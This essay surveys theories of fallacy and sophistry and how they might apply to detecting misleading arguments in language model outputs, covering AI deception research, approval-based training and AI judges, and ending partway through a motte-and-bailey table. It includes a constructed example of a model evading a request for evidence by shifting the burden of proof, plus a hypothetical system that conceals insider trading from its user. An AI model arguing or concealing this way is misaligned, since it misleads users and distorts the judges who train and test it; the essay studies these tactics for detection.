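# Detecting sophistical argument tactics in language model outputs

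## What makes an argument sophistical

Sophistry is argument that wins agreement without giving good grounds for it. The word comes from the sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who charged fees to train people to argue in public, and its bad reputation comes largely from Plato and Aristotle. Large language models now write arguments on almost any subject. People use these arguments to form opinions, and developers use judgments of them to train and test new models, so an argument that persuades for the wrong reasons can both mislead readers and distort training and testing.

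In a constructed example, a manager asks a model whether her company should try a four-day week, and the model answers that four-day weeks raise output. She replies that the one trial she knows of measured how content the staff were, not their output, and asks what the claim is based on. The model answers that exhausted people plainly work worse than rested ones, and asks whether she has any evidence that a fifth day adds anything. She has none and drops the point.

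Every statement in that second answer may be true, but it defended a claim about exhaustion, which the manager had never doubted, instead of the claim about four-day weeks that she had. It also left her to prove the opposite. She gave way without hearing any evidence about output, and the same answer would have worked equally well if four-day weeks cut output by a fifth.

### Aristotle's apparent refutations

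Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* is the oldest surviving treatise on sophistical arguments. In his account, a refutation uses what an opponent has granted to prove the contradictory of what the opponent maintains. The conclusion must follow necessarily, and it must contradict the same point in the same respect, relation, manner and time. A sophistical refutation only appears to meet these conditions. For example, two is double of one but not double of three, so a speaker can get someone to agree that the same number is both double and not double. The two claims do not contradict each other, because they compare two with different numbers.

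*Aristotle's Sophistical Refutations*, a modern study of the treatise, finds that each such fallacy has one cause that makes the argument look like a refutation and another that prevents it from being one. The appearance depends partly on the audience. Aristotle compared inexperienced listeners to people seeing from a distance. A manager who had run such a trial herself would probably have asked again for the output figures. Aristotle also held that a sophistical refutation is a refutation only relative to a particular answerer, because it depends on an assumption that person makes.

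### Honest error, lying and bullshit

A person who argues badly but believes both the claim and the argument for it is making an honest error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual philosophical view that lying means asserting something false that one does not believe. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, which can be done without a false statement by leaving something out.

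The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he fits his falsehood around it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without paying attention to the truth, and he hides that he isn't trying to get things right. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly of the Founding Fathers and divine guidance so that his listeners will think him a patriot. The orator does not much care what they believe about American history, and what he says may even be correct. Frankfurt compared bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and is still fake because of how someone made it.

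*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures these distinctions in language models. It treats the probability a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question as the model's belief, then records whether the model asserts or denies that statement when talking to a user. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between beliefs and assertions over many statements. If r is near +1, the model's assertions follow its beliefs, so a falsehood is an honest error. If r is near −1, the model regularly asserts the reverse of what it believes, which is lying. If r is near zero, the assertions have little to do with the beliefs, and the index approaches 1. These interpretations assume that the multiple-choice answer fairly measures belief, which is open to question.

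Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots are indifferent to truth in an important way. When the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted their abstract in its post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, several commenters objected that a program without motives cannot misrepresent what it is up to. *The Polite Liar* (2025) answers this objection by placing the indifference in the process that produces the text. It argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, whatever their accuracy, yields "bullshit without bullshitter".

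An argument can be sophistical whether the speaker is lying, bullshitting or sincere. A liar, a bullshitter or someone who sincerely supports a shorter working week could have written the answer about exhaustion, word for word. Sophistry is a matter of how an argument reaches its conclusion, whereas lying and bullshit are matters of the speaker's attitude to the truth. They can overlap, as when someone invents a quotation to win a point.

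### Whether sophistry needs intent

Calling someone a sophist is normally an accusation, and accusations seem to require intent. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) includes intent in its definition of a sophist as someone who offers an argument in the hope of persuading an audience, while knowing that it has, or quite possibly has, an invalid inference or a false premise. The article's main example is the "lying machine" of 2010, a program that stores its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what the audience believes, and also has a psychological theory of how people reason wrongly. We can check whether that machine "knew" its argument was bad by looking at its stored beliefs about the world, but language models have no separate, labeled stores of this kind.

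Aristotle offers less support than one might expect for the view that intent makes an argument sophistical. He remarked that quarrelsome people and sophists use the same arguments, but quarrelsome people want victory and sophists want a reputation they can turn into money. On this account, the motive determines what to call the arguer, and the reasoning is merely apparent in both cases.

Whether language models have motives is disputed. Williams and colleagues call it "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals and intentions in the sense that lying and deception require. There is now some evidence that models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role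 game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then tested whether one number per case, representing a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and they conclude that "belief" is a useful description of those models' behaviour. Weaker models did much worse. Evidence of belief does not establish an intention to mislead, however, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency people ascribe to them.

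An observer also cannot infer intent from the output alone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals that it did. The system does not select concealment because of its effect on the user. The user is still misled, and Shkolnikov grants that such behaviour can do harm, as poker-playing computers did to gamblers long ago.

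Several researchers on AI deception have worked around this problem by defining deception in terms of its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system's signals as deceptive when they lead the receiver into false beliefs and into actions that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a similar definition from the study of animal behaviour, and explicitly leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether models have any. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also judges deception by its effect on the person addressed.

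Williams and colleagues point out a drawback of leaving intent out of the definition. Anyone who hopes to detect lies by examining a model's internal states needs a definition of lying that refers to those states. Intent would also help with prediction, since a system that picks arguments for their effect on a judge should change them when the judge changes, while the coin-tosser would not. The drawback is small if the question is only whether an argument misleads the person weighing it, because the manager is equally misinformed whatever went on inside the model.

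### A definition by effect

A sophistical tactic is a move that raises a false claim's chance of winning an argument about as much as a true claim's, or more. A claim wins when the judge, a person or another model, accepts it. This definition has a precedent in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a Slate Star Codex blog essay on political persuasion. The essay calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of the side that is right, and calls violence a symmetric weapon because it serves either side. It says debate has this advantage only when the people debating are charitable and intelligent, and concedes that this may never happen in real life.

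Such a tactic makes a win weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a judge hears arguments for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, so each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. Without the tactic, 70 true claims and 40 false ones win, and a winning claim has a 64% chance of being true. With the tactic, 75 true claims and 65 false ones win, and that chance falls to 54%.

| | Without the tactic | With the tactic |
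|---|---|---|
| True claims that win | 70% | 75% |
| False claims that win | 40% | 65% |
| Probability that a winning claim is true | 64% | 54% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 65% | 55% |

"About as much" also covers a milder case. If a move adds ten percentage points to both rates, making them 80% and 50%, the judge is still right 65% of the time. But a win is slightly weaker evidence that a claim is true, because only 80 of every 130 winning claims are true, or 62%. By contrast, if good evidence, such as the output records from several trials, lifts the rate for true claims to 85% and leaves the rate for false ones at 40%, a winning claim has a 68% chance of being true and the judge is right 72.5% of the time.

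To estimate these rates, an experimenter has to give the same kind of judge many claims known to be true or false, argued with and without the move. The result holds only for that kind of judge and that kind of claim, much as Aristotle's apparent refutation holds only relative to someone. A trick that fools a hurried reader may have no effect on a specialist, in which case it isn't a sophistical tactic when used against the specialist.

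### Two hard cases

Vivid but accurate writing is a hard case for this definition. Slate Star Codex doubted that engaging documentaries would do much for the truth about smoking. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and tobacco companies can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. With good film-makers, both films could be accurate and persuasive. Where vividness helps false claims as much as true ones, the definition classes it as a sophistical tactic. This will seem harsh to honest writers, but the label carries no blame, and it does not fit all vivid writing. A concrete account of how a four-day week ran at one factory, including the shifts and the order book, gives the judge details to check. False claims are less likely to hold up when checked, so this kind of detail should help true claims more.

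The other awkward case is a fallacious argument for a true conclusion. Aristotle thought that merely apparent reasoning was sophistical "even though its conclusion be true", since it misleads us about the cause. The definition by effect also classifies such arguments as sophistical, but for a different reason. It rates a move by its effect across many claims, true and false, so one conclusion that happens to be true does not change the rating. In Aristotle's example, rhetoricians argue that a man is an adulterer because he dresses smartly and wanders about at night. The man may be one, but plenty of innocent men dress well and go out in the evening, and an audience that accepts the argument will condemn them too. Exposing the argument removes a reason for thinking him guilty but does not show that he is innocent.

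Another of Aristotle's examples has the same invalid form. The ground is wet after rain, so people who see wet ground suppose that it has rained. This does not prove that it rained, since someone may have emptied a bucket. But wet ground is far more common after rain than otherwise, and a judge persuaded by this argument will usually be right. Both arguments would fail a test of logical form, but the argument from wet ground, unlike the one from smart clothes, is mostly harmless in its effect. Theories of fallacy disagree about what makes such arguments faulty.

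### Approval training, AI judges and detector scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval. The developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the preference. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so a person prefers an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The original model then writes many new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. RLAIF follows the same procedure but uses an AI judge instead of people. The score reflects approval in both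 versions, so a sophistical answer gets the same reward as a sound one if the judges like both equally. Whether models learn sophistry this way is an empirical question.

An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade text. Its instructions contain the text, a description of what to look for, and the form the verdict should take, such as a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. A program collects the verdicts, and the judge can grade thousands of texts at little cost. Researchers check such judges against people. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and similar faults, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. However, the raters hardly agreed among themselves, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their majority is an unreliable standard. On the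 items where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer, the AI judge matched them every time.

Three figures describe how well a fallacy detector works. Recall is the share of fallacious arguments that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that it flags by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate checks 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are fallacious. It flags 80 of the fallacious arguments and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so its precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. On a test set of 1,000 arguments, half of them fallacious, the same detector flags 400 fallacious arguments and 50 sound ones, so its precision is 89%.

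## How argumentation theory defines and sorts fallacies

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate can be calculated only after someone has sorted the arguments into fallacious and sound ones. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with each other in ordinary language, have no agreed way of doing this. Many would accept, as a start, the working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*: an argument that seems better than it really is. They disagree about whether the underlying fault is a step that does not follow, a breach of the rules of discussion, a question the speaker cannot answer, or evidence too weak for the conclusion.

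### Aristotle's thirteen and the textbook list

Aristotle listed thirteen ways in which a refutation can be merely apparent, and sorted them by whether the appearance depends on language, as it does in six of them. Equivocation uses a word or phrase in two senses, as in the argument that death must be happiness because both are "the end of life", where "end" means the stopping point in one case and the purpose in the other. Amphiboly relies on ambiguous grammar. Combination and division change the meaning by grouping words differently, and accent changes it through pronunciation. "Form of expression" misleads because a word looks as if it belongs to a different category.

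The other seven are:

- accident, which confuses what is true of a thing with what is true of its incidental attributes;
- *secundum quid*, which drops a qualification;
- consequent, which reverses an "if … then", as people do when they infer rain from wet ground;
- non-cause, which blames an absurd result on a premise that played no part in producing it;
- begging the question, which assumes the point to be proved;
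- *ignoratio elenchi*, which proves something other than the point at issue;
- many questions, which treats two questions as one.

Aristotle's standard was strict proof, so his list is of little help with arguments that claim only to make a conclusion likely. Later writers added many fallacies of this kind. In 1690 John Locke described three ways of winning assent or silencing an opponent: exploiting people's deference to authority (*ad verecundiam*), demanding that they accept a proof or produce a better one (*ad ignorantiam*), and pressing them with their own principles (*ad hominem*). Locke did not call these fallacies, but his successors did, and they changed some of the meanings. *Ad hominem*, for example, now usually means an attack on the person. Irving Copi's influential 1961 textbook lists eighteen informal fallacies, eleven from the Aristotelian tradition and seven from the one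 Locke started.

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin called the typical textbook chapter on the subject "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". He reported that almost everyone defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Later scholars doubted that this definition was so widespread. The definition itself has serious problems. It leaves out begging the question, which is valid because any claim follows from itself. It also counts some good arguments as faulty. "The bakery has opened at seven every day this year, so it will open at seven tomorrow" is invalid, but its premise is a good reason to believe its conclusion.

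Gerald Massey added a logical objection in 1981. We can prove an argument valid by showing that it has a valid form, but we can't prove it invalid by showing that it has an invalid form, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. For example, "All men are mortal; Obama is a man; so Obama is mortal" is valid, yet it also fits the invalid form "P; Q; so R". Textbooks have been slow to respond to such criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 review in which David Hitchcock found little improvement since Hamblin in six widely used textbooks, each in at least its tenth edition.

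### Rules for a critical discussion

Hamblin wanted logicians to study fallacies as faults in dialogue. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst took up this idea in the 1980s in a theory they called pragma-dialectics. It starts with two people who disagree and want to settle the matter on its merits. In an ideal "critical discussion", they clarify what they disagree about, agree on starting points, argue, and then decide whether the defence succeeded. Ten rules govern these stages, and a fallacy is a breach of any rule by either party. A threat counts as a fallacy even if it isn't an argument, because it stops the other person from speaking freely.

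van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the current rules, which the table paraphrases.

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let the other party advance or question any standpoint | Threatening them |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint when asked | Offering only a personal guarantee |
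| 3. Standpoint | Attack only what the other party actually maintains | Refuting a distorted version (a straw man) |
| 4. Relevance | Use arguments that bear on the standpoint | Parading your own qualities |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Own up to your unstated premises and do not invent the other party's | Denying an assumption your argument needs |
| 6. Starting point | Do not misstate what both parties accept | Presenting a disputed premise as self-evident |
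| 7. Validity | Reasoning that you spell out in full must be valid | Reversing an "if … then" |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable pattern correctly | Citing an expert from the wrong field |
| 9. Concluding | Drop a standpoint if its defence fails, and drop your doubts if it succeeds | Treating a successful defence as absolute proof |
| 10. Language use | Be clear, and do not twist the other party's words | Using a word in two senses |

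The rules regroup the traditional fallacies. The appeal to authority, for example, becomes three faults. A speaker who says "you can take it from me" breaks rule 2, which places the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. One who defends a claim by displaying his own merits breaks rule 4, and one who cites an expert on a subject outside the expert's field breaks rule 8. The model's reply to the manager also broke rule 2, because it responded to her request for evidence by requesting hers.

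Ordinary people largely share these standards. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels asked participants to read short dialogues and rate one contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They tested 24 types of fallacy, together with sound moves that looked similar. On average, participants rated every fallacy below the midpoint of 4 except *tu quoque*, which answers criticism by saying that the critic does the same thing. They generally rated the sound moves as reasonable. However, the 24 types covered only four of the ten rules. The researchers also used clear-cut examples without emotive content, so the results don't show whether people would notice a disguised fallacy.

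The main difficulty for pragma-dialectics is that many arguments are not attempts to settle a disagreement. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, give the example of televised presidential debates, where the candidates want to win over the audience and neither expects to persuade the other. The pragma-dialectical rules either do not apply to such debates or condemn much that is reasonable in an election. A person can also draw a bad conclusion alone, without wronging another party to a discussion. Van Eemeren replies in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* that the norms stay the same while the criteria for meeting them vary somewhat with the setting. This preserves the rules, but judging whether an argument breaks them then depends largely on the criteria. Rule 8, for instance, requires a pattern of argument to be used correctly without specifying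 what correct use is.

### Walton's schemes and critical questions

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on that problem. An argumentation scheme is a pattern of everyday inference, such as arguing from what an expert says. Its conclusion is defeasible, meaning it stands until someone gives a good reason against it. Each scheme comes with critical questions that anyone who uses it must be able to answer.

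Walton defines a fallacy as something offered as an argument in a dialogue that seems correct but falls short of a standard of correctness and seriously obstructs the dialogue's purpose. He sorts fallacies into two kinds. A paralogism fails a requirement of its argumentation scheme, as bad appeals to authority do. A sophism is a tactic for unfairly getting the better of the other speaker, such as a threat, equivocation or begging the question. A definition based on effect can include both kinds, since a bad appeal to authority can help a false claim as much as an unfair trick can.

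The scheme for expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

- Source E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- So A is true.

In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) lists six critical questions for arguments from expert opinion. The table applies them to two invented arguments that a model might give the manager. Both cite the same doctor, who has studied sleep for twenty years.

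| Critical question | "She says night work shortens sleep, so it does" | "She says four-day weeks raise output, so they do" |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Twenty years of research | Twenty years of research |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Yes | **No: she has never studied how companies perform** |
| Opinion: what did E say that implies A? | She said it in a published paper | She said it in an interview |
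| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | No sign of bias or dishonesty | No sign of bias or dishonesty |
| Consistency: does A fit what other experts say? | Other sleep researchers agree | No expert has contradicted her |
| Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A? | Sleep records of several hundred nurses | One company's output figures |

The first argument gives the manager good reason to accept its conclusion for now. The second fails the field question. Its conclusion may still be true, and the company's figures are some evidence for it, but the doctor's standing adds nothing to them. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutter. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes that reason without showing that the object is another colour.

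A critic could try to defeat any expert by asking endless questions. Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon dealt with this in Carneades, a program for modelling arguments, by making the burden of proof depend on the question. If the critic asks what evidence the expert has, the speaker must supply some or the argument fails. But if the critic questions the expert's honesty or suggests that other experts disagree, the critic must support the suggestion, for instance by showing that the expert has lied before.

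An argument that passes these questions can fail them later, when new evidence appears. In 1985 the Getty Museum bought a statue of a youth that seemed to be ancient Greek. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its marble surface, a process he said took many centuries, and concluded that the statue could not be a forgery. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. The museum's label came to read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". Margolis was still an expert speaking within his field, but another expert's results now undermined his conclusion.

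Walton does not say how strong an argument is once some of its questions have been answered, and he conceded that nobody had solved the problem of adding up several arguments in Carneades. The six questions are not exhaustive, and each has subquestions. Moti Mizrahi challenges the scheme's basic inference, citing evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replied that Mizrahi had considered only the inference from "an expert says so" and left out the other premises and questions. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* counters that more questions do not help, because every version still assumes that an expert's judgment is evidence. That evidence is surely better for eclipse forecasts than for stock tips, but the scheme has no place for an expert's track record.

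### Arguments as evidence of varying strength

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford do put such numbers in. They treat an argument as evidence and use Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief, to calculate how far it should move someone. A fallacy on this account is an argument that gives its conclusion too little support. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, work through the argument from ignorance, which takes a lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to reject it. Their example is a drug that someone calls non-toxic because no toxic effect was observed. In general form, the calculation is:

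P(safe | no harm found) = P(no harm found | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(no harm found | safe) × P(safe) + P(no harm found | harmful) × P(harmful)]

Suppose a listener thinks a drug is 50% likely to be safe. A test catches 90% of harmful drugs and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, so a safe drug passes 90% of the time and a harmful one 10%. After a pass, the probability that the drug is safe is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the test catches only 20% of harmful drugs, with the same rate of false alarms, a harmful drug passes 80% of the time, and the probability after a pass is only 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%.

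The argument "No harm was found, so it is safe" has the same wording and form whether the test was good or poor. A safe drug is nine times as likely as a harmful one to pass the good test, but barely more likely to pass the poor one. After the poor test, the seller of a harmful drug can therefore truthfully say "no harm was found" almost as often as the seller of a safe one. If the judge accepts the argument whenever it is available, using it after a poor test comes close to a sophistical tactic.

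Prior belief affects the result too. A listener who was already 90% sure that the drug was safe ends up 91% sure after the poor test, mostly because of their prior belief. Hahn and Oaksford therefore separate how convinced people end up from how much an argument changes their belief. This explains what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists", which is valid but changes nobody's belief. They judge slippery slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to a bad outcome, by how likely the outcome is and how much it matters. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "Legalising cannabis will lead to more reggae", even if both outcomes are equally likely.

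The same argument can be adequate for one person and weak for another because their prior beliefs differ. Hahn and Oaksford accept this, but point out that people who agree about how reliable a test is must also agree about how strongly its result counts. Enough good evidence will bring their conclusions together, unless one of them began with complete certainty.

Walton objected that people often cannot put meaningful numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford answer that rough numbers are often enough, perhaps only five grades from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and that one can check whether changing the numbers changes the verdict. This works less well when the missing number is the point in dispute. In the drug example, the verdict depends on how many harmful drugs the test catches, and a seller and a critic may disagree about that number.

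Walton also favoured an old rule that a chain of deductively linked arguments is as strong as its weakest link, but probability theory does not guarantee this. If a conclusion follows deductively from ten independent premises that are each 90% likely, the rule rates the argument at 90%, while the premises guarantee only that the conclusion is at least about 35% likely. For a long argument, the lower figure seems the more sensible warning.

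### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues think the whole practice of naming fallacies rests on a mistake. They call their objection the fallacy fork because it offers two unattractive options. Its steps are:

1. A fallacy label needs a definition, which can be strict or loose. On a strict definition the speaker claims that the premises prove the conclusion, or come close to proving it. On a loose one the speaker claims only that they give it some support.
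2. Arguments that meet the strict definition are clearly bad, but people hardly ever make them.
3. Arguments that meet the loose definition are common, but how good they are depends on background facts that the definition leaves out, and many are reasonable.
4. Theories that look beyond the form of an argument, such as pragma-dialectics, face a version of the same choice.
5. So no fallacy label both fits many real arguments and shows that they are bad.

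Their first case is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold and feels better three days later. Even a committed homeopath would not say that one recovery proves the pill works. People do make weaker inferences from sequence to cause, but these are often reasonable. A person who feels sick a few hours after eating a wild mushroom has good reason to suspect the mushroom, but less reason if she is prone to airsickness and her plane has just taken off. These inferences all have the same form, so telling the good ones from the bad requires knowledge of mushrooms, homeopathy and air travel.

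The evidence for step 2 is weaker. Boudry and colleagues point out that textbooks rely on artificial examples. In an essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Maarten Boudry recalls looking for clear-cut fallacies and finding almost none. He says that students given the same assignment lower their standards for what counts as one. One person's search can't establish how common clear-cut fallacies are. A better reason to expect few is that a fallacy stated outright would fool hardly anyone. A speaker who wants to discredit a medical researcher might instead mention that she is "on the payroll" of a drug company and let the audience draw the conclusion. If challenged, he can deny having made an argument.

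Critics mostly attacked step 2. Boudry reports that Steven Novella, a sceptic with a blog and a podcast, advised him to "spend some time in the trenches", and that readers of the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* wrote that real examples were abundant. The two sides may be counting different things, since a critic with a looser definition will find more fallacies. Settling the disagreement would require a count under a definition that both sides accept.

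Another reply is that the fork is itself a false dilemma, because a definition can be loose about the pattern and still precise about what makes an instance fail. Boudry and colleagues anticipate this charge and answer that theorists such as Walton end up offering little more than warnings against pressing an argument too hard. That answer underrates the critical questions. The manager can look up whether the sleep doctor is an expert on company output, and a "no" is enough to defeat the argument. She has to look it up because the argument's wording doesn't contain the answer. The fork therefore works against labels based on wording or form, but much less well against a named question with a known answer.

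The probabilistic account avoids the problem by giving up a sharp line between fallacies and good arguments. Boudry and colleagues agree, and suggest that other theories should drop the notion of fallacy too. They think the label does harm, partly because people use it to dismiss reasonable arguments. Climate-change deniers, for example, accuse scientists of the *post hoc* fallacy for attributing warming to carbon emissions. Hitchcock similarly worried in 1995 that students who have taken a course on fallacies tend to see them where there are none. When Boudry and colleagues suspect a fallacy, they would rather ask for more information. Faced with a personal attack, they would ask what has to be true for the person's character to matter to the claim, which is very close to asking a critical question.

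### What a detector would have to look for

A model might write, "No study has found that this supplement causes harm, so it is safe." A detector built on the textbook list of fallacies would look for the argument's form, in this case "no evidence of X, so not X". It would need only the sentence, but it would also flag the same sentence about a medicine that researchers had tested thoroughly on 100,000 people.

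A pragma-dialectical detector would look for a broken rule, so it would need the conversation. The model broke rule 2 if the user asked which studies it meant and it told her to find one that showed harm, but not if nobody asked. The detector would also need to determine whether the user and the model are trying to settle a question on its merits or doing something else, such as practising for a debating contest.

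On Walton's account, the detector would look for an unanswered critical question. For arguments from ignorance, the main question is whether anyone has searched thoroughly enough to have found the harm if it existed. If the model's answer does not say, the detector must check other sources or report that the question is open.

A detector that followed Hahn and Oaksford would look for weak evidence. It would have to estimate how often such studies detect a harmful supplement, how often they raise a false alarm, and how likely harm was before the studies were considered. It would output a degree of support, and someone would still have to choose the level below which an argument counts as a fallacy.

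## Motte-and-bailey arguments

In a motte-and-bailey argument, the speaker asserts a bold claim, defends a more modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenge has passed. The listener can end up believing the bold claim even if every argument in the conversation is sound and none of them supports it.

### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), took the name from a type of medieval castle. It had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by land, the bailey, which was protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. Nobody wanted to live in the tower, which was dark and damp, but defenders could retreat there when attackers were too strong to stop at the ditch, and return to the land once the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim the speaker wants people to accept, and the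 motte is the one the speaker can defend.

Shackel calls his simplest case a Troll's Truism. It is a slightly ambiguous statement that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another, and the true reading makes the false one seem credible. For example, "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong. If challenged, the speaker explains that "morality" here means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which of course they partly learn from each other.

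Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power" and also that we should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substituted this definition into Foucault's own passage, it became a set of mundane remarks about institutions. A defender could reply that Foucault was offering a new theory of truth, not redefining a word. Shackel answers that on any adequate theory, "the sun revolves around the earth" is true only if the sun does. If social production were enough to make a belief true, the sun would have revolved around the earth in antiquity, when people believed it did. Whether this is fair to Foucault depends on how one reads him, and Shackel was writing a polemic, but the pattern he described doesn't depend on this example.

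In a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that he calls the motte-and-bailey a doctrine and not a fallacy because he takes a fallacy to be an invalid argument and a doctrine to be a body of propositions. Someone who holds such a doctrine can commit many fallacies, the crudest being "motte, therefore bailey". He also denied that moving between the two positions always involves equivocation. His distinction between a doctrine and a fallacy relies on the narrow definition of fallacy that Hamblin criticised. Pragma-dialectics counts the manoeuvre as a fallacy even if each argument in it is valid, because a speaker who fails to defend a standpoint and keeps it anyway breaks rule 9.

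### How the term spread

The term reached a wide audience through blogs, above all Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In one of its examples, a man sells a quack remedy that he promises will cure cancer. Shown evidence that it doesn't work, he says people need hope and even a placebo can relieve stress. When his critics leave, he goes back to telling patients it will cure their cancer. The post also applies the idea to the blog's own community, whose members, according to critics, define rationality as "whatever helps you achieve your goals" and then use the word to promote Bayesian statistics.

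Slate Star Codex calls the tactic a mirror image of "weak-manning", which replaces a strong position with the weak version held by its least sensible real supporters, because that version is easier to attack. A motte-and-bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other of these tactics indefinitely. The post recommends debating a specific proposition, such as whether quackery cures cancer, instead of whether quackery is "okay".

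The term has since spread beyond philosophy. Heterodox Academy says the strategy appears in debates about almost every important social issue, and *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* applies the term to arguments about the dangers of superintelligence.

### Why proving the modest claim misleads

In the clearest form of the tactic, the bold claim implies the modest one, but not the other way around. For example, the bold claim might be that four-day weeks raise output in most companies, and the modest one that they raise it in some.

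Suppose the manager from the earlier example thinks the bold claim ("most companies") is 20% likely and the modest claim ("some companies") 90% likely. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, both claims are true in 20, only the modest one is true in 70, and neither is true in 10. Proving the modest claim rules out those last 10. The bold claim is then true in 20 of the remaining 90, or about 22%. In symbols, where B is the bold claim and M the modest one:

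P(B | M) = P(B) ÷ P(M) = 0.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.22

A manager who treats the proof as settling the bold claim is therefore badly mistaken, since it should have raised her confidence in that claim by only two percentage points. The increase is small because she already thought the modest claim very likely. If she had given the modest claim only a 50% chance, proving it would have raised the probability of the bold claim to 40%. When nobody seriously doubts the motte, it is easiest to defend, but proving it adds almost no support for the bailey.

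The retreat is a sophistical tactic because a speaker who is wrong can use it nearly as often as one who is right. By the same numbers, the modest claim is true whenever the bold claim is true, and also in 70 of the 80 cases (87.5%) where the bold claim is false. A judge who accepts the retreat as a defence of the bold claim will therefore reward both speakers.

The evidence for the modest claim can count against the bold one. Suppose the speaker cites a trial of 60 companies in which output rose at 20 and fell at 40. The trial proves that some companies gain, but also makes it less likely that most do. The 22% figure applies only if the manager learns nothing except that the modest claim is true.

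In many real cases, the two claims are less closely related. In another of Slate Star Codex's examples, believers in a God who parts seas and heals the sick retreat to saying that "God" is just another name for the beauty and order in the universe. The two claims share a word, but the bold one does not strictly imply the modest one, and proving that the universe is orderly might not make a miracle-working God any more likely.

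### Similar moves

The table shows how four kinds of speaker might handle a challenge.

| Move | Opening claim | Reply to the challenge | Later claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | Output rises in most companies | "I only meant some companies" | Output rises in most companies |
| Honest concession | Output rises in most companies | "I overstated it. Some companies gain" | Output rises in some companies |
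| Honest hedging | Output may rise in most companies | "It may, but the evidence is thin" | Output may rise in most companies |
| No true Scotsman | Output rises in every well-run company | "If output fell, the company wasn't well run" | Output rises in every well-run company |

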